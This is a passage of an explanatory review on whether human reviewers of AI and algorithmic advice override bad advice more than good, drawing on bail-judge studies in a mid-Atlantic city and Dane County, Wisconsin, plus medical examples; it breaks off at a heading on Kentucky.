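# When human review of AI advice is no better than chance: evidence from courts, radiology, pathology and clinical medicine

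## What it means for review of AI advice to work, and to fail

Courts and hospitals now make many decisions with the help of software that estimates a risk, reads an image or proposes a diagnosis. The software may be a simple scoring formula or a large language model. In most of these settings its output is only advice, because a person, the reviewer, sees it and makes the final decision. The reviewer may be a judge, a radiologist, a pathologist or a physician. A final decision that departs from the advice is an override.

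Institutions that have people review AI advice expect reviewers to be more likely to override bad advice than good. Researchers have tested this in several fields, with widely varying results. Bail judges' overrides were mostly no better than chance, while in some other settings review clearly helped. In these studies, "no better than chance" means that reviewers were no more likely to override bad advice than good. Whether review improves on the software alone is a different and usually harder test, though the two are easy to confuse.

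### Why institutions keep a reviewer

The most familiar reason for human review is to catch errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system's output, and intervening when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it, to reduce the risks of using the system. Oversight can mean taking over when the system fails, detecting individual bad outputs, or, most demanding, reaching better results than either the person or the system would alone. Case-by-case review in a court or hospital requires at least detecting bad outputs. Some laws, including Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, require human oversight of high-risk systems.

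A reviewer may also have private information, meaning knowledge about the case that the AI lacks. A judge hears the defendant speak, and a physician can ask a patient what has changed since last week. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) suggests that clinicians can find out a patient's social circumstances and goals of care, while the software works only on digitised data. He calls this a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. If it holds, a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI on average could still improve on the AI's advice by overriding it in the few cases where the extra knowledge matters.

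The remaining reason is responsibility. Sánchez contrasts an identified, licensed clinician, who can answer for a diagnosis, with an AI system, for which accountability is spread across developers, deployers and users. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a ration shop in India's Aadhaar identity system that denied people food, where no identifiable person was effectively responsible for the denial. But naming a responsible person is not enough. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which an institution makes someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

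A reviewer's signature can satisfy the demand for a responsible person even when the reviewer's overrides are worthless. Researchers can check whether reviewers catch errors and add information the AI lacks by counting the outcomes of their decisions.

### Four outcomes and one difference

AI advice can be right or wrong, and a reviewer can accept or override it, which gives four possible outcomes. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call these correct adherence, wrong adherence, correct overriding and wrong overriding. When only two decisions are possible, such as release or detention, the reviewer's decision is right if they accept right advice or override wrong advice, and wrong otherwise.

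Discrimination, which here has nothing to do with unfair treatment, is the rate at which a reviewer overrides wrong advice minus the rate at which they override right advice. A reviewer who overrides 40% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice has a discrimination of 30 percentage points. A reviewer with zero discrimination overrides right and wrong advice at the same rate.

Psychologists make a similar distinction in signal detection theory, a framework for how people pick out a signal from noise. It separates sensitivity, the ability to distinguish the two, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a person wants before acting. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the framework to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses it to argue that two AI systems can leave their users with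 the same overall performance but different patterns of error. Sensitivity and the criterion correspond closely, but not perfectly, to discrimination and override rate. A reviewer who can tell good advice from bad but almost never overrides it will show discrimination near zero, so a low figure can reflect reluctance as well as inability.

### A worked example

The table uses an invented task with two possible decisions and 1,000 cases. The AI's advice is right in 900 cases and wrong in 100, so following it every time would give 900 right decisions. Each override of wrong advice adds one right decision, and each override of right advice removes one. The last column gives the expected result if the reviewer had chosen the same number of cases to override at random.

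| Reviewer's behaviour | Wrong advice overridden (of 100) | Right advice overridden (of 900) | Discrimination | Right final decisions | Same number of overrides by lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Overrides 18% by lot | 18 | 162 | 0 | 756 | 756 |
| Overrides 30% of wrong and 10% of right advice | 30 | 90 | +20 points | 840 | 804 |
| Overrides 70% of wrong and 5% of right advice | 70 | 45 | +65 points | 925 | 808 |
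| Overrides 5% of wrong and 20% of right advice | 5 | 180 | −15 points | 725 | 752 |

Approving everything and overriding at random both have zero discrimination, but approving everything produces 144 more right decisions. The advice is mostly right, so nine of every ten random overrides change a right decision to a wrong one, and only one corrects a mistake. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that if a reviewer cannot tell right advice from wrong, expected accuracy rises in a straight line with the share of advice accepted and never exceeds the accuracy of the AI alone. In the example, accepting the advice in an additional 10% of cases raises expected accuracy by 8 percentage points.

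Anything that persuades such a reviewer to accept more advice will therefore improve the results without improving anyone's judgment. An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is close to an example of this. Adding written explanations to the AI's advice raised the share of cases in which people relied on it appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice was not measurably different for right and wrong advice.

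The reviewer who reaches 840 right decisions beats the lottery by 36, so the overrides carry information, but the institution would have had 60 more right decisions by following the advice every time. If the AI's accuracy is *a*, the reviewer's gain over the lottery, as a share of all cases, is 2*a*(1 − *a*) times discrimination, so any positive discrimination beats chance. Beating the AI alone requires more than half of the overrides to be of wrong advice. Since right advice outnumbers wrong advice nine to one in the example, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to override a given piece of wrong advice as a given piece of right advice. The reviewer who reaches 925 is fourteen times as likely, and the one who reaches 840 only three times. With advice that is 99% accurate, the ratio would have to exceed 99.

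The accuracy of the advice also limits how often a reviewer can usefully override it. Schoeffer and colleagues show that when advice is 90% accurate, anyone who overrides more than 20% of it must do worse than the AI alone, however perceptive they are. In 1,000 pieces of such advice, 100 are wrong, so a reviewer who overrides more than 200 corrects at most 100 errors and introduces more than 100 new ones.

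Positive discrimination does not prove that the reviewer looked at the advice. A physician who ignores the AI and is right in 70% of cases, whether or not the AI is right, would appear to override 70% of the wrong advice and 30% of the right advice. That is a discrimination of 40 points, with 700 right decisions in 1,000 cases.

The example so far treats all errors as equally harmful, which is a strong assumption in medicine or criminal justice. Suppose each error the reviewer catches would have done five times as much harm as each error the reviewer introduces. The reviewer with 840 right decisions then prevents 150 units of harm and causes 90, and is worth keeping. The example also assumes only two options. With a longer list of possible diagnoses, a physician can rightly reject the AI's suggestion and then choose another wrong one, so review may not improve accuracy even when more than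 half of the overrides are of AI errors.

### What the reviewer would have decided alone

The four outcomes don't show whether the advice changed the decision. A reviewer who accepts correct advice may have been influenced by it, or may have reached the same answer independently, as a physician who ignores the advice can. To separate the two, researchers ask for an answer before they show the advice and again afterwards. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains, only cases of initial disagreement then count, because when the person and the AI agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI.

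Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, based two measures on this design. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their answer when they were right at first and the advice was wrong. A perfect reviewer scores 100% on both. Each failure of self-reliance is a negative consultation, in which the person changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice.

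Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance have to be read together, as the same paper's experiment shows. Two hundred people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. Among participants who saw the verdict without any explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. This means they switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost exactly as often as they switched to right advice. They seem mostly to have been reluctant to change their minds. Schemmer and colleagues take the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, which seems too generous. Participants who also saw which words had influenced the AI switched to right advice about 39% of the time and to wrong advice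 about 31% of the time, a modest sign that they could tell the two apart. Neither group ended up significantly more accurate than it had been unaided.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, also start from the person's own first answer. Their baseline for joint decisions is the better of the person alone and the AI alone. They divide the shortfall from the best attainable result into a part caused by following the AI too often or too seldom and a part caused by following it in the wrong cases. The same division can be applied roughly to the reviewer with 840 right decisions, who overrode the AI 120 times. If placed perfectly, those overrides would have corrected all 100 of the AI's errors and overturned 20 correct answers, leaving 980 right decisions. So of the reviewer's 160 wrong decisions, 20 come from the number of overrides and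 140 from their placement, and telling this reviewer to override more or less often would not fix most of the problem.

Recording people's first answers before they see the AI's output has drawbacks, however. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions include no such independent judgment, and that people may cling to a first guess once they have stated it. The design has also been used mostly in laboratories so far. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used the two-step procedure and 20 relied on lay participants. Studies of judges and physicians often lack a recorded first answer.

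### Ways for review to go wrong

Overriding is random when it does no better than overriding the same number of cases picked by lot. The term describes the result, not the reviewer's state of mind. A judge who overrides the advice whenever a defendant arrives late is consistent, but the overrides are random in this sense if lateness is unrelated to errors in the advice. Small studies can also make review look random when it isn't. In a sample with ten errors, overriding one more of them raises the override rate on wrong advice by ten percentage points, so chance can easily hide a real difference.

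Inversion is negative discrimination, meaning that the reviewer rejects right advice more often than wrong advice, as in the last row of the table. Schoeffer and colleagues mention reliance "worse than chance" only in passing, as less relevant in practice. But it could happen if an AI picks up faint signs that a radiologist cannot see, because the radiologist may then find its advice least plausible in the cases where it is most useful.

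Erosion is the loss of the reviewer's own skill or scrutiny through continued use of the AI. Because it happens over time, researchers cannot detect it with a single round of measurement. A reviewer could slip from the fourth row of the table to the third, from 925 right decisions to 840, and go from improving the results to worsening them while still beating chance throughout. Lost skill may not show up in assisted decisions, in which case researchers have to test the reviewer without the AI. Sánchez therefore treats loss of unassisted skill as a separate risk from automation bias.

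Automation bias means giving the AI's advice more weight than it deserves relative to one's own information. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in the 1990s in research on pilots and automated cockpit aids. They distinguished two errors: missing a problem because the aid raised no alarm, and following a wrong instruction from the aid when other instruments contradicted it. The opposite mistake, giving advice too little weight, is called automation neglect.

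Negative consultations are the most visible sign of automation bias, but they don't prove it. If the earlier physician, who is right in 70% of cases, follows the advice every time, then out of 1,000 cases the physician changes 70 right answers to wrong ones and 270 wrong answers to right ones, which raises the number of right answers from 700 to 900. Someone who gives good advice its proper weight will sometimes follow it when it is wrong, so a count of negative consultations means little without a count of corrections.

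Random overriding, inversion and erosion are convenient labels for sorting the evidence, not settled terms. The wider literature has no agreed terms either. Raees and Papangelis found three competing schemes for classifying reliance on AI. Switching from a wrong initial answer to correct AI advice is "appropriate reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third.

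## Bail judges whose overrides were mostly no better than chance

The best-known evidence that reviewers may do no better than chance comes from one American court. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied how bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city used a risk-scoring tool. They estimated that 90% of the judges got worse results than the algorithm alone would have, and that nearly 70% did no better than chance. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the study in 2025, and its abstract reports the same main results. The detailed figures come from the 2023 working paper.

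### The court and its risk scores

A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until the case ends. In this city, the law allows judges to consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new offense. Judges are supposed to release the vast majority of defendants while keeping misconduct low.

The tool is a formula, built from local records, that adds up points for factors such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions, pending charges and being on probation or parole. Judges see two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, along with a recommendation. The recommendation is to detain whenever the new-arrest score is 6, which happened in about 16% of cases. Otherwise it is to release, often with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

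The same document gives judges facts that the formula leaves out, such as a description of the charges, the defendant's address and any concerns a pretrial services officer has noted. Judges generally made up their minds from this document before the hearing. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on video from the jail, and the judge typically asked no questions. These judges had far less information beyond the formula than a judge who questions the defendant and hears from both sides, so the results may not carry over to courts with fuller hearings.

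The data cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 12% of cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention, or 18% overall. The algorithm recommended release far more often, so the two kinds of override were similar in number. Judges detained 3,784 people against its advice and released 3,142 against it. They did pay attention to the tool, since the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switches from release to detention.

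### Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate

A judge may override a recommendation because they think the algorithm's risk estimate is wrong for that defendant, or because they want to release more or fewer people than the tool's designers did. A lenient judge releases more defendants and could see more misconduct for that reason alone, even if they are excellent at assessing risk.

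Angelova and colleagues remove this difference by holding the release rate fixed. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants. The benchmark is the misconduct rate that would result from releasing the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If the 80 people the judge actually released have a higher rate, the judge's departures from the algorithm's ranking made the results worse. A judge who follows the ranking and only moves the cutoff matches the benchmark exactly, even if that means overriding many recommendations.

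This comparison doesn't classify individual overrides as right or wrong, so it doesn't measure how well judges tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Nobody can know whether a recommendation to detain was right if the person stayed in jail. And a recommendation to release someone with a 10% risk of missing court isn't a mistake just because that person later misses court.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

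The benchmark can't be calculated from court records alone. The judge will have detained some of the 80 people with the lowest scores, and the records can't show whether they would have missed court or committed a new offence if released. Counting only the low scorers whom judges released would create what economists call a selection problem. If judges tend to detain the low scorers who really are dangerous, the algorithm will look better than it is.

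The court's rota offers a way around this problem. About 60 judges rotate through a court that sits day and night, so for people arrested at the same time and place, it is close to chance which judge they get. Each judge should therefore see a similar mix of defendants. If one judge releases everyone with a score at or below some cutoff, those releases show how defendants in that score range behave when released, including the kinds of defendants other judges would have detained.

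Few judges release every defendant who scores below a given cutoff, so the researchers estimated the misconduct rate if one did. For each of nine cutoffs, they plotted each judge's release rate for defendants below the cutoff against the misconduct rate of those the judge released. They fitted a straight line through the judges and extended it to a release rate of 100%, then joined up the nine results. The estimated misconduct rate was 11.5% if the court released the 69% of defendants with the lowest scores, 13.8% if it released the lowest 84.5%, and 14.7% if it released everyone.

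The final step corrects for luck, because the sample includes judges with as few as 100 cases, whose results could easily look good or bad by chance. In the raw estimates, 76% of judges did worse than the algorithm. After the correction, the estimate is 90%. It rises because the average judge did worse than the algorithm, so some of those who appeared to beat it had probably been lucky. The correction assumes that true differences between judges roughly follow a bell curve.

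### What "random" means in this study

The study's lottery would ignore the risk scores and choose defendants at random, releasing the same share as the judge does. Defendants chosen this way are on average like all the others, so their expected misconduct rate is 14.7%, the rate for all defendants, whatever share is released. The researchers' graph shows this benchmark as a flat line.

That is a little different from picking the same number of overrides at random, because a judge who did so would still follow the algorithm most of the time and keep some of its benefit. By rough arithmetic from the study's estimates, a judge who picked the usual number of each kind of override at random would have a misconduct rate of about 14.4%, compared with about 13.5% for the algorithm alone at the same release rate. A judge with a rate above 14.7% therefore did worse than both kinds of random choice.

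A judge can do worse than a lottery only if the people the judge detains would have behaved better than the people the judge releases. Most of these judges' decisions followed advice that was somewhat useful, so their overrides would have to be worse than uninformative, tending to detain lower-risk defendants and release higher-risk ones. "No better than random" therefore, if anything, understates what Angelova and colleagues estimated for most judges, but that estimate is also the least certain of their main findings.

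### How firm the results are

Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been if the algorithm alone had chosen whom to release, at the same release rate as each judge. The difference is nearly five times its standard error of 0.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Angelova and colleagues calculate that following the algorithm at those release rates would have prevented about 300 incidents of misconduct a year.

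The estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm has a standard error of 6 percentage points. The estimate that 69% did worse than the lottery has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of them. The researchers' checks also show that the lottery comparison depends much more on choices made in the analysis than the algorithm comparison does.

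| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Flexible curve in place of the straight line | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for the time and shift of the case | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Defendants aged 25 or younger | 84% | 30% |
| Defendants aged 26 or older | 90% | 82% |
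| Felony charges only | 78% | 14% |
| Charges below felony level | 81% | 80% |

In every row, most judges do worse than the algorithm. The share who do worse than the lottery ranges from 14% to 92%. Most judges beat the lottery in felony cases and in predicting who would miss court, so their decisions there carried some information.

Both comparisons depend on extending those lines. Without them, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0%, if every detained defendant would have committed misconduct, to 98%, if none would have. Angelova and colleagues also extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge had gone and made extreme assumptions about the remaining defendants. The share was then between 87% and 90%. The range is narrow because at least one judge had usually released everyone at the lower cutoffs, so few outcomes had to be assumed. This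 is good support for the comparison with the algorithm.

The lottery benchmark depends on a single estimate, that the misconduct rate would be 14.7% if the court released everyone. Among defendants whom judges actually released, the rate was 15.9%. Together, these rates imply that only about 9% of detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, which is hard to believe of people whom judges chose to detain. If the 14.7% estimate were two standard errors too low, the implied rate for detained defendants would be about 21%, and judges as a group would do better than the lottery.

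Another reason for caution is that judges who released more people did not have higher misconduct rates, although they should have if judges detained the riskiest people first. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes an earlier study with a similar pattern, in which stricter judges jailed additional people from all parts of the risk range. So the line may well be flat because judges sorted people poorly. But if lenient judges were also better at spotting risk, a straight line extended to a 100% release rate would underestimate misconduct there, and the judges would look worse than they were. Angelova and colleagues found the better judges spread evenly across release rates, which counts against this explanation. However, they identified those judges using the same extended lines, so the check isn't fully independent.

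### The overrides had reasons

Judges' overrides were related to defendants' records and circumstances. Defendants whom judges detained against the algorithm's advice had an average of 12.9 earlier arrests, compared with 7.0 for those released as advised. They were also more often on probation or parole (52% against 18%) and more often homeless (13% against 3%). A pretrial services officer had recommended departing from the algorithm in 31% of these cases, compared with 6% of cases where the judge accepted the advice to release. When the algorithm recommended detention, judges were more likely to release defendants with fewer arrests and those who were not on probation or parole.

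A lawyer who watched these judges for a month could probably have learned to predict many of their overrides, even though the results were no better than random overrides would have produced.

One likely problem is that the score already included several of the judges' apparent reasons for overriding it. Being on parole raises a defendant's score, so a judge who then detains the defendant because of the parole counts the same fact twice. Among defendants with the same risk score, judges were about 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release those who were on probation or parole.

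### What separated better judges from worse ones

Angelova and colleagues separated the 43 judges with at least a 90% estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm from the other 19, who were more likely to be good. Because of this high threshold, the group of 19 is larger than the 10% of judges estimated to beat the algorithm. Misconduct was 1.5 points below the algorithm's benchmark for the better group and 3.5 points above it for the worse group. Luck probably exaggerates this gap, since the researchers used the same outcomes to sort the judges.

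Some of the difference lasts, though. Among judges with at least 100 cases in each half of their time in the data, those who did one percentage point worse than the algorithm in the first half did about 0.7 points worse than it in the second.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores, and gave similar weight to the facts in the formula. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from those facts alone. If the judges had followed these predictions, both groups would have got nearly the same results, slightly worse than the algorithm's. The better judges' actual decisions led to better results than the predicted ones, while the worse judges' decisions led to worse results. Only 0.7 points of the worse group's 3.5-point shortfall came from predictable use of the formula's inputs.

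Angelova and colleagues conclude that the better judges used private information well, while the same kind of information added noise to the worse judges' decisions. This is plausible, but "private information" here mostly means whatever the model could not explain. When the researchers added the extra facts from the judges' documents to the model, the explained part of the difference rose only from 0.7 to about 1.0 points, leaving most of it unexplained.

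Some differences between the two groups may help explain why one group's overrides were worse. Judges in the worse group were 9 percentage points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address, compared with 3 points in the better group, although such an address was not a strong predictor of misconduct. The worse group also gave too little weight to warnings from pretrial officers that did predict misconduct. In a survey completed by 28 of the judges, the better ones placed more importance on mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances when setting bail, and less on race. These survey differences are only about two standard errors.

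Better judges also attached different conditions to release. They were 13 points more likely to require supervision, 9 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment, and 10 points less likely to set money bail. Supervision and treatment may themselves prevent misconduct, so these judges might have had better results without being any better at choosing whom to release. The comparison with the algorithm can't separate the effect of the conditions from the judges' skill at choosing.

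The most direct evidence of noise is that judges' decisions changed after cases that had nothing to do with the defendant. After judges heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, then returned to normal. The fall was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. A graph in the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the release rate of the worse group of judges down by about 12 points in the second shift. The better group did not measurably react, but the difference between the groups falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

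Such an event provides very little information about the next defendant, and a different judge had usually released the person arrested. If judges had applied the extra caution to riskier defendants, misconduct among the people still released should have fallen. The estimated change was close to zero, but the standard error was 2.5 points, so the study could have missed a real improvement.

Experience, sex, race, party registration and a law degree did not reliably predict which judges did well, but police experience did. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, and their misconduct rates relative to the algorithm were 2.5 points higher than those of other judges. The researchers tested several characteristics, so one could have stood out by chance, but the misconduct estimate is more than three standard errors from zero. Former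 prosecutors in this mid-Atlantic city did no worse than other judges. Research on nearly 70,000 New York City arraignments, which one of its authors describes in Inquest, found that judges who had been prosecutors or police officers were about 4% more likely to order detention, though harsher judges may still be accurate.

Angelova and colleagues say that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise for the court to draw up a list of good ones, which is a problem for any plan to let only skilled judges override the algorithm. The estimate that 10% of judges beat the algorithm has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero.

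### Whether misconduct is the right measure

All these results assume that a good bail decision is one that predicts misconduct. The law in this court supports that assumption, and the researchers tested it in several ways. To allow for judges who care more about violence than about missed court dates, they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. A willingness to accept more misconduct in return for treating racial groups more equally doesn't explain the poor results either. About a third of judges had smaller gaps than the algorithm between the release rates of white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, but the more accurate judges tended to have smaller gaps.

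A judge could still have aims that none of these checks would catch. If a judge releases a mother because her children have nobody else, and she then misses a court date, the study counts that against the judge. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues more broadly that accuracy may not be the most important goal of a justice system, and that people may regard human decisions as more legitimate. It also gives a narrower reason for keeping the power to override: the data behind a recommendation may be wrong or the case unusual.

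Some of the judges' other motives are more self-interested. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and soon afterwards they returned to their earlier behavior. Misconduct hardly changed. Defendants had presumably not become more dangerous just before the vote, so how often these judges overrode the advice depended partly on their own electoral position. Judges with such motives may be better at predicting misconduct than their decisions suggest, but that does not help the people they detain.

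### Doctors and written guidelines

People also depart badly from advice when it comes from written medical guidelines rather than software. In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2021) studied how physicians treat atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. According to Angelova and colleagues, measurable differences in how much patients would benefit from treatment did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and many physicians' decisions were no better than random.

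The word "measurable" matters because the physicians may have had private information. Angelova and colleagues also cite Finkelstein and others (2022), who found that physicians and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, possibly because they know more about when the guidelines don't fit.

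## Other courts: a randomised trial of risk scores and Kentucky's bail recommendations

Angelova and colleagues measured how accurate bail judges were after seeing risk scores, but not how the scores had changed their accuracy. Research in Wisconsin and Kentucky examines more directly how advice affects judges' decisions. In the Wisconsin study, the algorithm did worse than the judge, which seems to contradict the finding that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

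### A trial that withheld the scores in half of cases

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave its judge a risk assessment in about half of bail cases. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) say they believe this was the first real-world randomised trial of how such scores affect judges. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and staff gave the judge a printout only for even-numbered cases. The printout showed the scores, a recommendation and the defendant's age and criminal history. Only the clerk knew the upcoming numbers, so prosecutors could not steer cases into either group.

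The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court and of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula turns these scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, where the defendant promises to return to court but pays no money. The judge also always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

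The published analyses cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, present their results as an illustration of a method, not the trial's final findings. They describe "the same human judge" deciding with and without the scores, so the results may reflect one person's habits. The table gives the counts from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

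| Judge's decision and tool's recommendation | Judge not shown the scores (943 cases) | Judge shown the scores (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge signature bond, tool cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge cash bail, tool signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in 24.5% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation therefore reduced disagreement by less than a fifth. In most of the cases where the judge still disagreed, the decision would probably have been the same without the recommendation.

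The judge who saw the scores overrode 48% of recommendations for cash bail and 11% of those for a signature bond. These rates are close to the 54% and 12% in the mid-Atlantic city. The scores did not make the judge harsher or more lenient overall, since almost exactly three-quarters of defendants in each group received a signature bond.

### Scoring decisions when some outcomes are missing

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. The judge can give a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again, or impose cash bail on someone who would not have been arrested again if given a signature bond. As in the mid-Atlantic city, the court records show the first kind of error but not the second.

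Because the groups were assigned at random, the share of defendants who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be the same in both, apart from chance. Each of these defendants gets either a signature bond, which the records show was the right decision, or unnecessary cash bail. If the share correctly given a signature bond is one percentage point higher in one group, the share given unnecessary cash bail must be one point lower in that group. The researchers can therefore estimate the difference in error rates without knowing either group's error rate.

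Imai and colleagues published counts from a slightly earlier version of the data. Without the scores, 22.4% of all defendants received a signature bond and were arrested again, and 52.4% received one and were not. With the scores, the figures were 21.3% and 53.1%. Releases followed by another arrest therefore fell by about one percentage point, and unnecessary cash bail must have fallen by about 0.7 points. The total error rate was just under two points lower with the scores, but by a rough calculation the margin of error is about seven points either way.

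Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between cases and also found no significant improvement. They call their estimates relatively precise, and the result does count against a large benefit, but a sample this size could easily have missed an improvement of a few percentage points. The best rule they found for showing the scores only in selected cases, mostly those with high scores and a violence flag, lowered the estimated error rate by only one percentage point. Danser, Greiner and colleagues, in *Abbreviated Summary of Final Report*, describe a similar pattern for the trial as a whole, with decisions moving modestly towards the recommendations but no matching change in new crime.

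The researchers also looked separately at cases where the tool recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended a signature bond, and again found no clear gain. They conclude that the judge "does not necessarily override" the recommendations correctly, which is a weaker claim than saying the judge overrides them at random. The method estimates how much seeing the advice changed the judge's accuracy, so it would also show no gain for a judge whose disagreements were well founded both before and after seeing it.

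### The judge against the score and a language model

The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to work out what would have happened if it had. They only needed to look at cases where the judge and the tool disagreed, because when the two agree, they are either both right or both wrong.

In the group without scores, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, and the records show which of them were arrested again. The judge also imposed cash bail on 89 people for whom the tool recommended a signature bond, and it is unknown whether they would have been arrested again on such a bond. Even if none of the 89 would have been, the tool would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge as long as at least 90 of the 195 had no new arrest. Among everyone in the group without scores who received a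 signature bond, about 70% had no new arrest. The researchers' full calculation confirms that the tool would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail.

The tool's disadvantage on total errors is less certain. When the outcome is any new arrest, the data clearly favour the judge only if one unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by an arrest. Below that ratio the comparison is inconclusive, though the data did not favour the tool at any ratio the researchers tried.

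The preprint reports that the tool also made significantly more total errors in predicting missed court dates and violent crime. The violent crime result is weak evidence about anyone's ability to judge risk, because only about 6% of defendants were arrested for a violent offence, while the judge imposed cash bail on 25% and the tool recommended it for 36%. Never imposing cash bail would probably have produced fewer total errors on violent crime than either.

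Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the same comparison with Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in 2024. They gave it the facts that go into the risk scores and asked whether to impose cash bail. Llama 3 also would have imposed much more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, with no clear difference in bad releases. It had no police account of the arrest and nothing from the lawyers. The result is a reason not to give an off-the-shelf model a short list of facts and adopt its answers, but it is weak evidence about newer models or models given the same information as a judge.

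### How the algorithm can win in one court and lose in another

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues took the Dane County recommendations as issued, with a cutoff that resulted in recommendations for cash bail far more often than the judge imposed it. A score could rank defendants by risk better than the judge and still do worse in this second comparison because its designers had set the cutoff too low, which could be fixed without changing the score. Imai and colleagues suspected something like this, since they found the recommendations unnecessarily severe unless a new crime is considered much worse than unneeded bail.

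The cutoff probably explains more of the contradiction than anything else. It is also why the weight given to each kind of error matters so much more in Wisconsin. At a fixed release rate, releasing a safer defendant in place of a riskier one is an improvement however one weighs jail against crime. When the judge and the tool impose bail at different rates, which is better depends on how many unnecessary bail orders one would accept to prevent one arrest.

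The studies also measured different decisions and outcomes. The mid-Atlantic study covers decisions to release or detain defendants, and it counts both missed court dates and new arrests as misconduct. The main Wisconsin results cover cash bail and new arrests. Cash bail is not equivalent to detention, because some defendants pay it and are released. In Imai and colleagues' published data, 23% of defendants given cash bail were arrested again. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as the right decision for anyone who would have been arrested again if released on a signature bond, even if cash bail would not have prevented the arrest.

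The judges may also have differed. If the Wisconsin results come from one judge, that judge could resemble the minority in the mid-Atlantic city who beat the algorithm. The Dane County judge also had the officer's account and sometimes heard from lawyers on both sides. That probably gave the judge more private information than the mid-Atlantic judges had, but the trial did not test whether this information helped.

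So the Wisconsin trial does not refute the mid-Atlantic finding, but it does show that a court can't assume its tool would do better than its judge, especially if the court adopts the tool's recommendations along with its scores.

### Kentucky adds a recommendation to an existing score

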